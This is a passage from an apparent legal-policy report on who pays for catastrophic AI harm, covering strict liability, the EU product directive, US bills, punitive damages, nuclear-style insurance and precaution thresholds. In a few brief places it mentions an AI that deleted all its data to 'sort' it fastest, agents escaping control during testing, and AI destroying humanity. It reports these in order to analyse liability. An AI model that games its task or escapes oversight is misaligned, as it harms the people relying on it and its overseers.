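The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, argues for strict liability in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). Its main practical argument is that victims cannot prove carelessness when only a few companies have access to the evidence. Porcaro adds that jurors would no longer have to use cutting-edge research to decide what counts as reasonable care. A company would also have less incentive to avoid investigating its own model, because it would have to pay for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger.

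The requirement that the activity not be in common use is a serious obstacle. Few companies train frontier models, but the commentary to the *Restatement (Third)* treats electricity supply as common, even though few companies run power lines, because the wires reach almost every home. A court could treat chatbots as common for the same reason. Supporters would have a stronger case if they defined the activity narrowly, for example as testing models for hacking ability with their safeguards removed. Even then, the rule may not cover stolen data, since courts, as Porcaro concedes, have traditionally applied it to physical harm.

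Opponents of strict liability also argue that a developer that pays for all the harm from its models but earns only part of the benefit may hold back products that do more good than harm. This is a reasonable objection to strict liability for every mistake a chatbot makes. It is less persuasive for mass deaths, because a company that is unwilling to release a product if it must pay for such deaths probably shouldn't release it.

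Some opponents of strict liability think lawyers should work out specific duties of care first. They argue that engineers can't learn what to do from a bill for damages, and that courts have managed to set standards for other technical products. If negligence is too hard to prove, a legislature could make the developer prove that it was careful. These critics add that people had usually seen blasting with dynamite and other abnormally dangerous activities do harm before courts put them in a special category, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

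*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) suggests when to apply negligence and when to apply strict liability. A toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and Judge Posner refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable for shipping it. He reasoned that careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. On that view, a failure to isolate an AI model properly during testing is an ordinary negligence case, and legislators can write a clear duty to isolate tests properly. Strict liability better suits the risks that remain after a developer has taken every known precaution, such as loss of control over a model that passed its tests.

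A legislature would probably have to make that change. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts are reluctant to add activities to the list and usually stop applying strict liability to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it. A developer might therefore escape strict liability by releasing its model for anyone to download, even though it could then no longer correct or withdraw the model.

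### Claims that expire before the harm appears

Most claims have a limitation period, which often starts when the victim discovers the injury or should have discovered it. Some also have a fixed cut-off, known in America as a statute of repose, that runs from the defendant's act or the sale of the product. This cut-off can end a claim before the victim knows about the injury.

Landowners in North Carolina learned in 2009 that industrial solvents had contaminated their well water. CTS Corporation had sold the site in 1987, and state law barred claims more than ten years after a defendant's last act. In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that the Superfund law could delay the start of the limitation period but did not affect the ten-year cut-off, so the landowners' right to sue had expired about twelve years before they learned of the danger.

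Time limits on lawsuits are useful because witnesses die, companies need to know when they can no longer be sued, and jurors might judge an old decision by what scientists learned later. But a ten-year limit gives a developer little reason to worry about harm that takes twenty years to appear.

Evidence about an AI failure can also disappear faster than evidence about a landfill, where the chemicals may still be in the ground. A developer can replace a model within months, change its filters even more often, and delete old conversations. An expert then couldn't reproduce the failure. A legislature could require developers to keep each released model, its filters and its test results for as long as anyone could bring a claim. Kierans and colleagues likewise want better safety documentation, because courts can't establish responsibility if they can't see what a laboratory did.

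### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. According to the preamble, the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, even if customers use the system over the internet.

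The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. The company can rebut both presumptions.

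The directive also gives an attacker's victims an advantage they lack in California, because it does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when someone else's act contributed to the damage. The victims would still have to show that the model was defective. The developer might reply that its model only gave the attacker information, which the preamble says is not a product. The victims' best answer is that the model is software and the defect was in its safeguards.

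A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. This defence could matter most for the first disaster of a new kind. But researchers have published so many warnings about AI that a developer might struggle to prove that a defect was undiscoverable. Member states can also remove the defence for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

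A victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product entered the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. If a model released in January 2027 helped someone spread a carcinogen, a person who fell ill in 2045 would still be in time, but a person who fell ill in 2055 would not. A substantial update counts as a new product and starts a new period. The 25-year limit covers only personal injury, not financial losses from AI that are slow to appear.

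Companies cannot claim under the directive, and it does not cover purely financial loss or professional data. Hugging Face would get nothing under it for July's breach. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped such a company by making carelessness easier to prove in claims under national law. The Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026).

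EU member states have been slow to adopt the product rules. Only Hungary had passed its law by June 2026 (Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*). Five days before the deadline, Ireland had not published a draft (Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). In Britain, strict product liability generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical object (SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*). In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed extending strict liability to software and AI (Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"*, 2026).

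### American bills and what triggers them

American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. A woman is suing xAI for both negligence and strict product liability over sexual images that its chatbot made from her photographs, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). Legislators and campaigners have proposed clearer rules, which differ mainly in how much harm triggers them and whether the victim must prove fault.

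| Measure | Status | Harm covered | Fault the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code section 1714.46 | In force since January 2026 | Any | Whatever existing law requires |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 | Death, injury, property damage, financial or reputational injury, or severe distress | Carelessness, or none if the product was defective |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Published in July 2026 for states to adopt | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or over $1 billion in property damage | None |
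| Illinois SB 3444 | Introduced in February 2026 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or help with a weapon of mass destruction | Intent or recklessness, if the developer published its safety reports |

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the four nonprofits cite in their suit, bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. It gives victims no new claim, and a developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. When a model does something nobody expected, that may be much the same argument as blaming its autonomy.

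The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) treats unexpected skills and behaviours as part of a product's design, so a developer could not dismiss them as accidents. But a victim who claims the design was careless must normally show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. This is easy if the developer left out a standard filter, but very hard if nobody knows how to build a safer model that is equally capable. The bill waives this requirement if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill suits delayed harm well because victims have four years to sue from when they should have discovered both the harm and its cause, with no fixed cut-off.

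The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would declare frontier AI abnormally dangerous, so judges would not have to weigh the six factors. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, it does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so ten deaths a month from a developer's models would reach the threshold in ten months. Victims would have six years to sue from when they should have discovered their injuries. However, a developer that released its model for anyone to download would be strictly liable only for foreseeable harm within five years of the release.

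The bill's threshold could produce odd results. If a model killed 99 people in a year, their families would have to prove carelessness or a defect under existing law, but one more death would remove that burden for all of them. A slow poison could kill 60 people a year for a decade, 600 in all, without reaching the threshold for deaths.

Illinois's SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), takes the opposite approach to disasters of about the same size. A developer that published the required safety reports would be liable only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). If a developer was careless but not reckless and its model contributed to the deaths of 100 people, their families could recover damages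 under the Future of Life Institute's bill but would get nothing from the developer under SB 3444.

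## Harms larger than any developer can pay for

Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they could still collect only what the developer can pay. Once the possible loss exceeds everything a company owns, a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. Researchers have proposed making developers pay for such risks in advance, through much larger awards after small accidents and through compulsory insurance like that required of nuclear power stations.

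### The limit set by a company's assets

An AI model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss creates an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If its developer is worth $100 billion, it can lose at most that much, so it expects to pay at most $10 million a year, one hundredth of the expected loss. In general, a company with assets *A* that faces a larger possible loss *L* bears only *A*/*L* of the expected loss it creates.

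The Hand formula requires that developer to install the filters that cost $100 million a year and halve the risk. But the filters reduce the damages it expects to pay by only $5 million a year, so a company that considered only its own costs wouldn't install them. Strict liability doesn't solve this, because it affects whether a company must pay, not how much money it has.

These figures are close to those of a real developer. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that investors expect to value it at more than $1 trillion. Victims of a $10 trillion disaster would probably never receive most of that value, because the shares would collapse. Anthropic has also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, so its suppliers might compete with the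 victims for whatever was left.

Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". Extinction is the extreme case, because no court would remain to award damages. The developer's managers would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful regardless of the law, unless they think the danger is negligible.

### Punitive damages after smaller accidents

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of a longer law review article, he suggests doing this through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. If a developer's model caused a modest accident, and the same conduct had also risked a disaster too large to insure, the court would add a sum for that larger risk. The developer would then pay before a catastrophe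 could bankrupt it or close the courts.

A simple formula for this principle is:

punitive damages = *D* × *e* × *U*/*C*

*D* is the compensation owed for the accident. *U* is the expected yearly loss from the uninsurable disaster, and *C* is the expected yearly loss from smaller accidents. The elasticity, *e*, measures how much precautions that reduce the smaller accidents also reduce the risk of disaster. If they reduce the accidents by 10% and the risk of disaster by 5%, *e* is 0.5.

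Suppose the developer's models cause a $50 million accident about once every two years, so *C* is $25 million a year. *U* is $1 billion a year, or 40 times *C*. With an elasticity of 0.5, the court multiplies the compensation by 20, and the developer owes $1 billion in punitive damages for each accident, or $500 million in an average year. If a precaution makes these accidents 10% rarer, the developer saves $50 million a year in expected punitive damages. The precaution also reduces the risk of disaster by 5%, which is worth the same $50 million a year. The developer therefore has the right incentive to take the precaution, even though it could never pay for the disaster.

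Elasticity determines which accidents should lead to these awards. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. Fixing such errors probably does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so the elasticity and the punitive award are both near zero. The breach of Hugging Face is a stronger candidate, because better isolation of hacking tests might also prevent a much worse accident.

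American courts can't do this under existing law. They award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for calculating them from a harm that never occurred. He thinks courts have the power to change both rules but legislatures are more likely to do so. A legislature could also announce the rule in advance, whereas courts have to wait for a case. If AI capabilities improved very suddenly, the first cases might not finish in time to influence anyone.

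### Objections to Weil's proposal

Trout (2024), an independent researcher, warns in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that punitive awards this large might violate the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, and the award in the example is 20 times. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that jurors may not punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the case, but Weil's proposal would have jurors count people who have not yet been injured.

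An older decision, *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), gives him some support. The court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more. But in *Philip Morris* the court explained that it had meant only potential harm to the plaintiff. A legislature could not override these limits by statute, but it could avoid many of them by charging developers a fee in advance instead of punishing them afterwards.

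Weil accepts that his plan would work badly if small accidents were rare. If the $50 million accident happened once in 200 years, the award would have to be $100 billion to have the same effect, which is everything the developer owns. A large enough disaster would also push the award beyond what the developer could pay. At $10 million per life, human extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, not counting future generations. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction would require an award of $8 trillion after each accident, even if accidents were as frequent as in the first example. When a reader suggested spreading liability across programmers, operators and companies, Weil replied that this would raise the largest payable sum less than tenfold.

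Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. A company could stop its agents from touching payment systems, for instance, which would prevent thefts but do little to keep the agents under control. Weil acknowledges this danger and relies on elasticity to address it, allowing punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent more of the small accidents would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That is the right condition, but to apply it a court would need evidence about precautions the company never took.

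Trout doubts that courts can estimate any of this well. For the three-step attack described earlier, the punitive award for the same $50 million accident could range from $10 million to $10 billion, depending on which estimate the court accepted. Trout adds that a developer facing such unpredictable awards might consider it less risky to spend money on good lawyers than on safety research. Weil hopes that technical researchers can improve the estimates. Tests could probably show them which precautions prevent both kinds of accident, but the probability of a disaster that has never happened will remain much harder to establish.

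Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with coverage that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. Even a developer that ignored the risk or expected no small accidents would have to persuade an insurer to cover it before training or releasing a model.

### How nuclear power pays for accidents

Nuclear operators have faced the same problem since the 1950s. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers offered only $60 million of cover, so the government promised another $500 million. Congress later required the industry to fund most of that additional cover instead.

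The present system has two layers. In 2024, an operator had to buy $500 million of private insurance for each site with a large reactor. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors in the country must contribute, whether or not they did anything wrong. Each owes up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With some 95 reactors, the two layers provide about $16 billion, and liability is capped at that total. Congress has promised to take whatever further action it decides is necessary, but victims have no guarantee of full payment.

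The operator's cover pays for a nuclear accident whether the operator, a supplier or a builder caused it. For a serious release of radiation, operators must also give up the defence that they were careful, which makes their liability strict in practice.

Most other countries with reactors use similar rules, many of them under the Paris or Vienna conventions. Both conventions place liability on the operator alone, so victims don't have to work out which supplier was at fault. The United States belongs to neither, but it has joined a separate convention that provides extra international money after an accident.

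| System | Who is liable | Money available | Above that amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Price-Anderson | Anyone at fault, but the operator's cover pays | About $16 billion in 2024 | Congress decides |
| Revised Paris Convention | Operator only | At least €700 million from the operator | Member states add money, up to €1.5 billion in total, if they have joined a supplementary convention |
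| Revised Vienna Convention | Operator only | At least 300 million IMF drawing rights, roughly $400 million | Each state decides |
| Japan | Operator only, without a cap | ¥120 billion of compulsory cover, then the operator's own assets | The state can help the operator to pay |

The revised Paris and Vienna conventions allow claims for death or injury up to 30 years after an accident, five years longer than the EU's product rules allow.

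Japan's experience with nuclear liability shows that unlimited liability adds little when the loss is large. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the operator, TEPCO, paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, over 80 times its compulsory cover. It could pay only because the state supplied the money, and the government took control of the company in 2012. An accident of that size would also cost several times the American liability limit.

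### Copying the nuclear model for AI

Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, also from 2024, proposes similar rules for frontier AI. They would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, without proof of carelessness, up to a cap well above what it could pay from its own assets. It would also have to carry insurance.

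Trout wants insurance to be compulsory partly because overconfident developers may get ahead of careful ones, a problem that van der Merwe and colleagues noticed. A premium replaces a large cost that might never arise with a certain cost this year, so even an overconfident developer has to take it into account. Requiring every developer to buy cover also keeps insurers from attracting only the most dangerous ones.

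He also expects insurers to act partly as regulators. They have too few past accidents to calculate prices from, so they would need to model how a disaster could happen and inspect the developers. No single insurer could cover the risk, so they would have to form a pool, and would then share an interest in safety research and stricter rules. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers American reactors, sends specialised engineers to inspect them. The industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also inspects reactors. Its inspectors once showed a utility's board and the federal regulator warnings that the utility's managers had ignored, and the utility lost its chief executive and chief operating officer as a result.

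Insurers would find AI models harder to inspect than reactors, because models change faster and engineers can't test them part by part. Exclusive liability could also excuse too many people. A customer who carelessly gave an agent control of a power grid, for example, would pay the victims nothing. Trout replies that customers can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. This argument is more convincing for an agent that escapes during testing than for one that a customer has badly misused.

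Trout suggests that raising the cap much above, for example, $200 billion would not make developers more careful and would only lead them to do less. But doing less is a good result if a model's risks exceed its benefits. Also, in the Hand example, the fair premium under a $200 billion cap would be about $20 million a year, before the insurer's costs and its charge for uncertainty. That is twice what the uninsured developer expects to pay, but only 2% of the risk, so the developer would still save money by leaving out the $100 million filters unless the insurer or a regulator required them.

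### The state as last insurer

For risks that no private pool could cover, Trout wants the government to become the insurer and charge a fee for each large training run based on how dangerous it is. The federal government once charged nuclear operators for its promise to cover accidents, but it calculated each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power by a fixed rate. An operator could therefore lower the fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running it more safely.

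To set the AI fee, officials would estimate how costly each disaster would be and survey experts, including the developers, on how likely it is. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward honest answers by paying more for those that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted. If 30% of the experts put the risk of some disaster above 1%, but on average they had predicted that only 15% would, those who gave that answer would earn a bonus. The method relies on people's tendency to think that others share their views. An expert who believes the risk is high will expect that answer to be more common than others predict, so he expects to earn the most by giving it.

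Developers would still want to report low risks to reduce their fees. Trout would therefore ignore a developer's own answers when calculating its fee and ensure that most respondents were independent. He would also fine collusion heavily and reward people who reported it.

The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with many backers. To find a project's total funding, officials would add the square roots of the contributions and square the sum. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, of which the government would pay $12 million. If one developer gave the whole $4 million, the government would add nothing.

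This plan would give developers a clearer signal than Weil's, because they would know the fee before training a model rather than after an accident. But the scoring method only rewards honesty, and honest experts can all be wrong about something none of them has seen. The fees could also become enormous. At $10 million per life, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from a training run would cost $80 billion. Charging this would in effect ban most such training, and a government that charged less would have to explain which part of the expert estimate it rejected.

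Trout concedes that governments, like developers, are judgment-proof against existential risk. Nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation after extinction, so for that risk the scheme is a tax on danger rather than insurance.

### Whether a cap is a subsidy

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act say its liability cap subsidises nuclear power, because operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million a year for each reactor, while in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000. The value depends mostly on the probability of very large accidents, which nobody knows well.

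Whether a liability cap subsidizes AI developers depends on what one compares it with. In the Hand example, a developer that paid a $20 million premium under a $200 billion cap would leave $980 million of the yearly risk to victims and taxpayers, which is a subsidy of that amount compared with a rule that made it pay for the full risk. But under ordinary liability, bankruptcy would already leave victims and taxpayers with $990 million of the risk. A cap above the company's assets, with compulsory insurance, therefore slightly reduces the existing subsidy, while a cap below the company's assets would increase it.

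Trout defends keeping premiums affordable because AI may also bring benefits that its developers cannot charge for. Those benefits could justify public support, but a legislature could fund useful research openly, without making dangerous training cheaper. A government promise to compensate victims for losses above the cap would be fairer to them, but it would not make developers more careful unless they paid for it.

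In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the US Supreme Court upheld the cap on nuclear liability, then $560 million. It reasoned that victims got an assured fund in return and did not have to prove fault. An AI statute that limited liability without requiring insurance would be harder to defend on that reasoning.

### What insurers will cover in 2026

Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the expertise, as well as the money, to cover a catastrophe, according to CBS News. The nonprofits suing the company cite a 10 November filing for this warning, but it already appeared in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its share sale. The company also described the AI insurance market as "nascent and evolving", in a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

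Even ordinary claims can exceed a developer's insurance. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In the filing, Anthropic also discloses that it has promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit.

Insurers worry most about many customers suffering losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's faulty AI agent, but not a thousand such losses from a single failure (Tom's Hardware, *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*). Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $400 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims a year, or $4 billion, and can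 set its premiums accordingly. If all the customers depend on the same AI model and fail together, the average is still $4 billion a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $400 billion in a year when the model fails.

Some insurers have already excluded that kind of loss. Chubb agreed to cover certain AI incidents but not events that could affect many customers at once. In 2025 WR Berkley proposed to exclude any claim resulting from the use of AI, according to The Decoder. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general business liability policies across 49 states. Insurers do not necessarily add the exclusions they file to their policies, and the article describes the rollout so far as limited.

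Older policies without an AI exclusion may still pay for some harm. But cyber policies usually exclude physical injury, as Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic* reports, so a hospital whose patients died after an AI-run attack might have to claim under another policy. Bloomberg Law reports that some new AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Read strictly, the black-box exclusion could apply to most advanced AI models.

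The market may improve as insurers gain experience, but this could take a long time. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, CSIS, a Washington research institute, estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. It also says that cyber insurers never developed ways to verify their customers' security, so they learned to price risk without doing much to reduce it. This is a serious problem for Trout's proposal, which depends on insurers inspecting developers as nuclear insurers inspect reactors. A legislature that made AI insurance compulsory would probably also have to require access for inspectors and provide public cover for losses that private insurers refuse to insure.

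## Whether the thresholds should change for irreversible AI harm

If a catastrophe would leave nobody to compensate, the law can help only by preventing it, but many legal tests allow preventive action only when harm is likely or imminent. Three American legal scholars have argued for looser tests. Richard Posner would act whenever a precaution costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. Cass Sunstein would pay extra to preserve options that an irreversible choice would close off. Matthew Tokson would regulate even if nobody can calculate the probability of harm.

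### Posner on expected cost

Posner's *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006) uses the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami to explain why a government has to compare the yearly cost of protection with the yearly expected loss, not with the loss from the whole disaster. If such a wave kills 250,000 people once a century, it kills 2,500 a year on average. Sirens, telephoned warnings and teaching people to recognise the signs would probably cost less than any reasonable estimate of the losses from tsunamis. Moving people away from the coast would work even better, but in most places it would cost too much compared with the yearly expected loss.

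On this view, a harm doesn't have to be likely or near before the law acts against it. In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, a chapter of his book *Catastrophe* (2004), Posner complained that the law was making "little contribution to the control of catastrophic risks". The book concentrates on asteroids, particle colliders, climate change and bioterrorism. According to Parson's review, *The Big One* (2007), Posner set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they would become a real threat only after decades of scientific advances.

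When nobody knows the probability of a disaster, Posner divides the amount people spend each year on preventing it by the loss it would cause. The result is the yearly probability at which that spending would be about right. He put spending on asteroids at $4 million a year. An asteroid two kilometres wide might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss he valued at $3 quadrillion, so the implied probability was about 1 in 750 million. The actual estimate was about 1 in 250,000, or 3,000 times higher, so he concluded that governments should spend more.

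An official could use the same method for AI without settling the dispute among experts. Suppose a government spends $1 billion a year to prevent an AI disaster that would cost $10 trillion. That spending implies a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. Anyone who thinks the risk is much higher should want to spend more, if more spending would help.

Parson points out that Posner's method lacks that condition. If no available measure can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is nothing, however terrible the disaster would be. Parson agrees that all four of Posner's risks deserve more attention, but he thinks the calculations do little to prove it. For example, Posner's expected loss for the collider falls from $500 million to $10,000 when the calculation uses the lowest limit that a team of physicists had put on the probability.

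### Sunstein on keeping options open

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argues that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should keep the "option" to prevent it later, even if that means accepting a burden now, such as a delay. They could then decide what to do when they know more.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in one 1974 paper, and Claude Henry in another, worked out the logic of irreversible decisions. If a company builds on a wild valley today, nobody can restore the valley after learning how valuable it was, whereas a company that waits can still build later. A calculation that uses only today's average estimates leaves out this difference and so favours building too early.

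Suppose an AI developer wants to let anyone download a model, after which it could never recall the copies. The model would bring benefits of $20 billion in the first year and $180 billion afterwards. There is a 1% chance that it has a dangerous ability that would lead to a $10 trillion loss, and a year of testing would reveal whether it has that ability.

| Choice | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Net value |
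|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $200 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year without testing | $180 billion | $100 billion | $80 billion |
| Test for a year, then release only if safe | $178.2 billion | 0 | $178.2 billion |

Releasing the model now would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but testing it first is worth $78.2 billion more. That advantage comes entirely from what the tests show, so a pause without learning anything would be worse than an immediate release. If the tests never flag a safe model as dangerous, waiting is better as long as they detect a dangerous one a little more than one time in five.

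The argument for waiting is weaker if the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer could withdraw it at the first sign of trouble and might learn more from cautious use than from another year of tests. This is a good reason to regulate downloadable models more strictly than hosted ones, unless the feared harm could happen before anyone had time to react.

A statute that used the word "irreversible" without defining it would be too broad. Sunstein's *Irreversibility* (2010) notes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backwards. The word can also refer to the loss of valuable flexibility or of something unique, such as a species. Delaying AI can do irreversible harm too, if a patient dies waiting for a medicine it would have helped to discover.

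In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein gives three further reasons to guard against the worst case. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And some dangers have no known probability. The first two reasons are consistent with Posner's approach, since they explain why governments do less than an expected-cost calculation would recommend. The third is a bigger problem for that approach, because there may be no reliable probability to use in the calculation.

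### Tokson on risks nobody can quantify

Tokson's *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy because no past event resembles such an extinction. Tokson, a law professor, answers that governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. If a new technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he would use the maximin rule, which is to choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is the least bad.

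He also thinks that experts can make a rough estimate by considering the chance that people build AI more capable than themselves, that its goals conflict with human interests, and that it then destroys humanity. There is some history for each part. Computers already beat people at chess and Go. One AI system, trained to sort data quickly, found that the quickest way was to delete it all. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. If the three chances were 50%, 20% and 10%, the combined chance would be 1%.

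These examples show that each step is possible, but not how often it happens. The number of species that humans have wiped out is weak evidence of how often a machine that people built, and can partly inspect, would wipe out humans. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every example and still call the 1% figure a guess.

Maximin doesn't avoid the problem either. It ignores how likely the worst outcome is, so somebody must first decide that the risk is more than trivial, and that takes at least a rough probability. It also can't rank two policies that have the same worst outcome. If a ban left AI development to a reckless rival, extinction could be the worst case with or without the ban. Tokson accepts that regulation would be unjustified if the innovation likely to be lost outweighed the harm prevented, which puts him closer to Posner than his use of maximin suggests.

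His best point is that if regulators must wait for a precise number, a developer whose technology is new and poorly understood is safer from regulation than one whose product has a long record of measured accidents.

### A break-even rule

A simple rule combines Posner's comparison with Parson's correction. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe if nobody acts and *L* the loss it would cause. Let *C* be the cost of a measure, including the benefits that people give up because of it, and *e* the share of the risk that the measure removes. The measure prevents an expected loss of *p* × *e* × *L*, so it is worthwhile when

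*p* > *C*/(*eL*)

If a measure costs $100 billion and removes half the risk of a $10 trillion loss, the threshold probability is $100 billion divided by $5 trillion, or 2%. The cost and the probability must cover the same period, so a measure that costs $100 billion every year is justified only if the risk is at least 2% every year.

| Case | Cost (*C*) | Loss (*L*) | Share of risk removed (*e*) | Probability needed |
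|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $100 billion | $10 trillion | 1/2 | 2% |
| Cheap filters | $100 million | $10 trillion | 1/2 | 1 in 50,000 |
| A less effective measure | $100 billion | $10 trillion | 1/20 | 20% |
| Everyone alive dies | $100 billion | $80 quadrillion | 1/2 | 1 in 400,000 |
| A thousand times as many future people are also counted | $100 billion | about $80 quintillion | 1/2 | about 1 in 400 million |

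A court that acts only when a $10 trillion disaster is more likely than not would be using the right threshold only for a measure that costs $2.5 trillion and halves the risk. If a measure halves the risk for less, the court would act too late.

As with the Hand formula, a regulator has to compare the cost and effect of each extra step. The rule also leaves out the value of information. A temporary measure that gives researchers time to find out whether the danger is real can be worth taking even if the probability of harm is below the threshold.

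### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

As with the simple sliding scale, the required probability falls towards zero as *L* grows without limit. Someone who values every possible future generation could then demand that a judge shut down any laboratory over a scenario with a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening. The rule could justify stopping almost any activity, because almost any activity might conceivably end the world.

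Treating extinction as an infinite loss can justify either banning AI or allowing it, because a ban also has some tiny chance of causing extinction, perhaps by preventing the invention that would have stopped a pandemic. If the loss is infinite on both sides, both expected losses are infinite too, and the judge is left to compare two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

Posner tried to soften the effect by cutting the value of a life a hundredfold when the chance of death is below one in a million. Parson finds none of Posner's reasons persuasive. The cut also gives strange results. Posner valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, a fifth of the $3 quadrillion he gave for an asteroid that killed a quarter of the people then alive. A developer could also reduce the counted loss by 99% by lowering its risk from just above one in a million to just below.

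A better reply is to require some evidence before the size of the harm counts. The EU court's rule against conjecture does this, as does the German court's demand for a coherent account of how the collider would destroy the Earth. A claimant would have to describe the steps to the catastrophe and support at least the early ones with tests or experience. This would exclude most invented disasters but allow a claim about a model that had helped with a virus in testing. Claims about loss of control would remain difficult.

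A legislature could add a minimum probability of harm, but a developer might divide its risk into pieces that each fall below that minimum. If the minimum were one in a million for each training run, a thousand runs with a risk of 0.9 in a million each would all fall below it, though their combined risk would be about 1 in 1,100. To prevent this, the minimum would have to apply to the combined risk of a developer's whole programme, and ideally to that of the whole industry.

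Defenders of the break-even rule can also reply that this objection concerns tiny probabilities, whereas many experts put the risk from AI at 1% or more. Many experts do give such estimates, but these are opinions, so a court should still ask what supports them.

### Precautions that do harm

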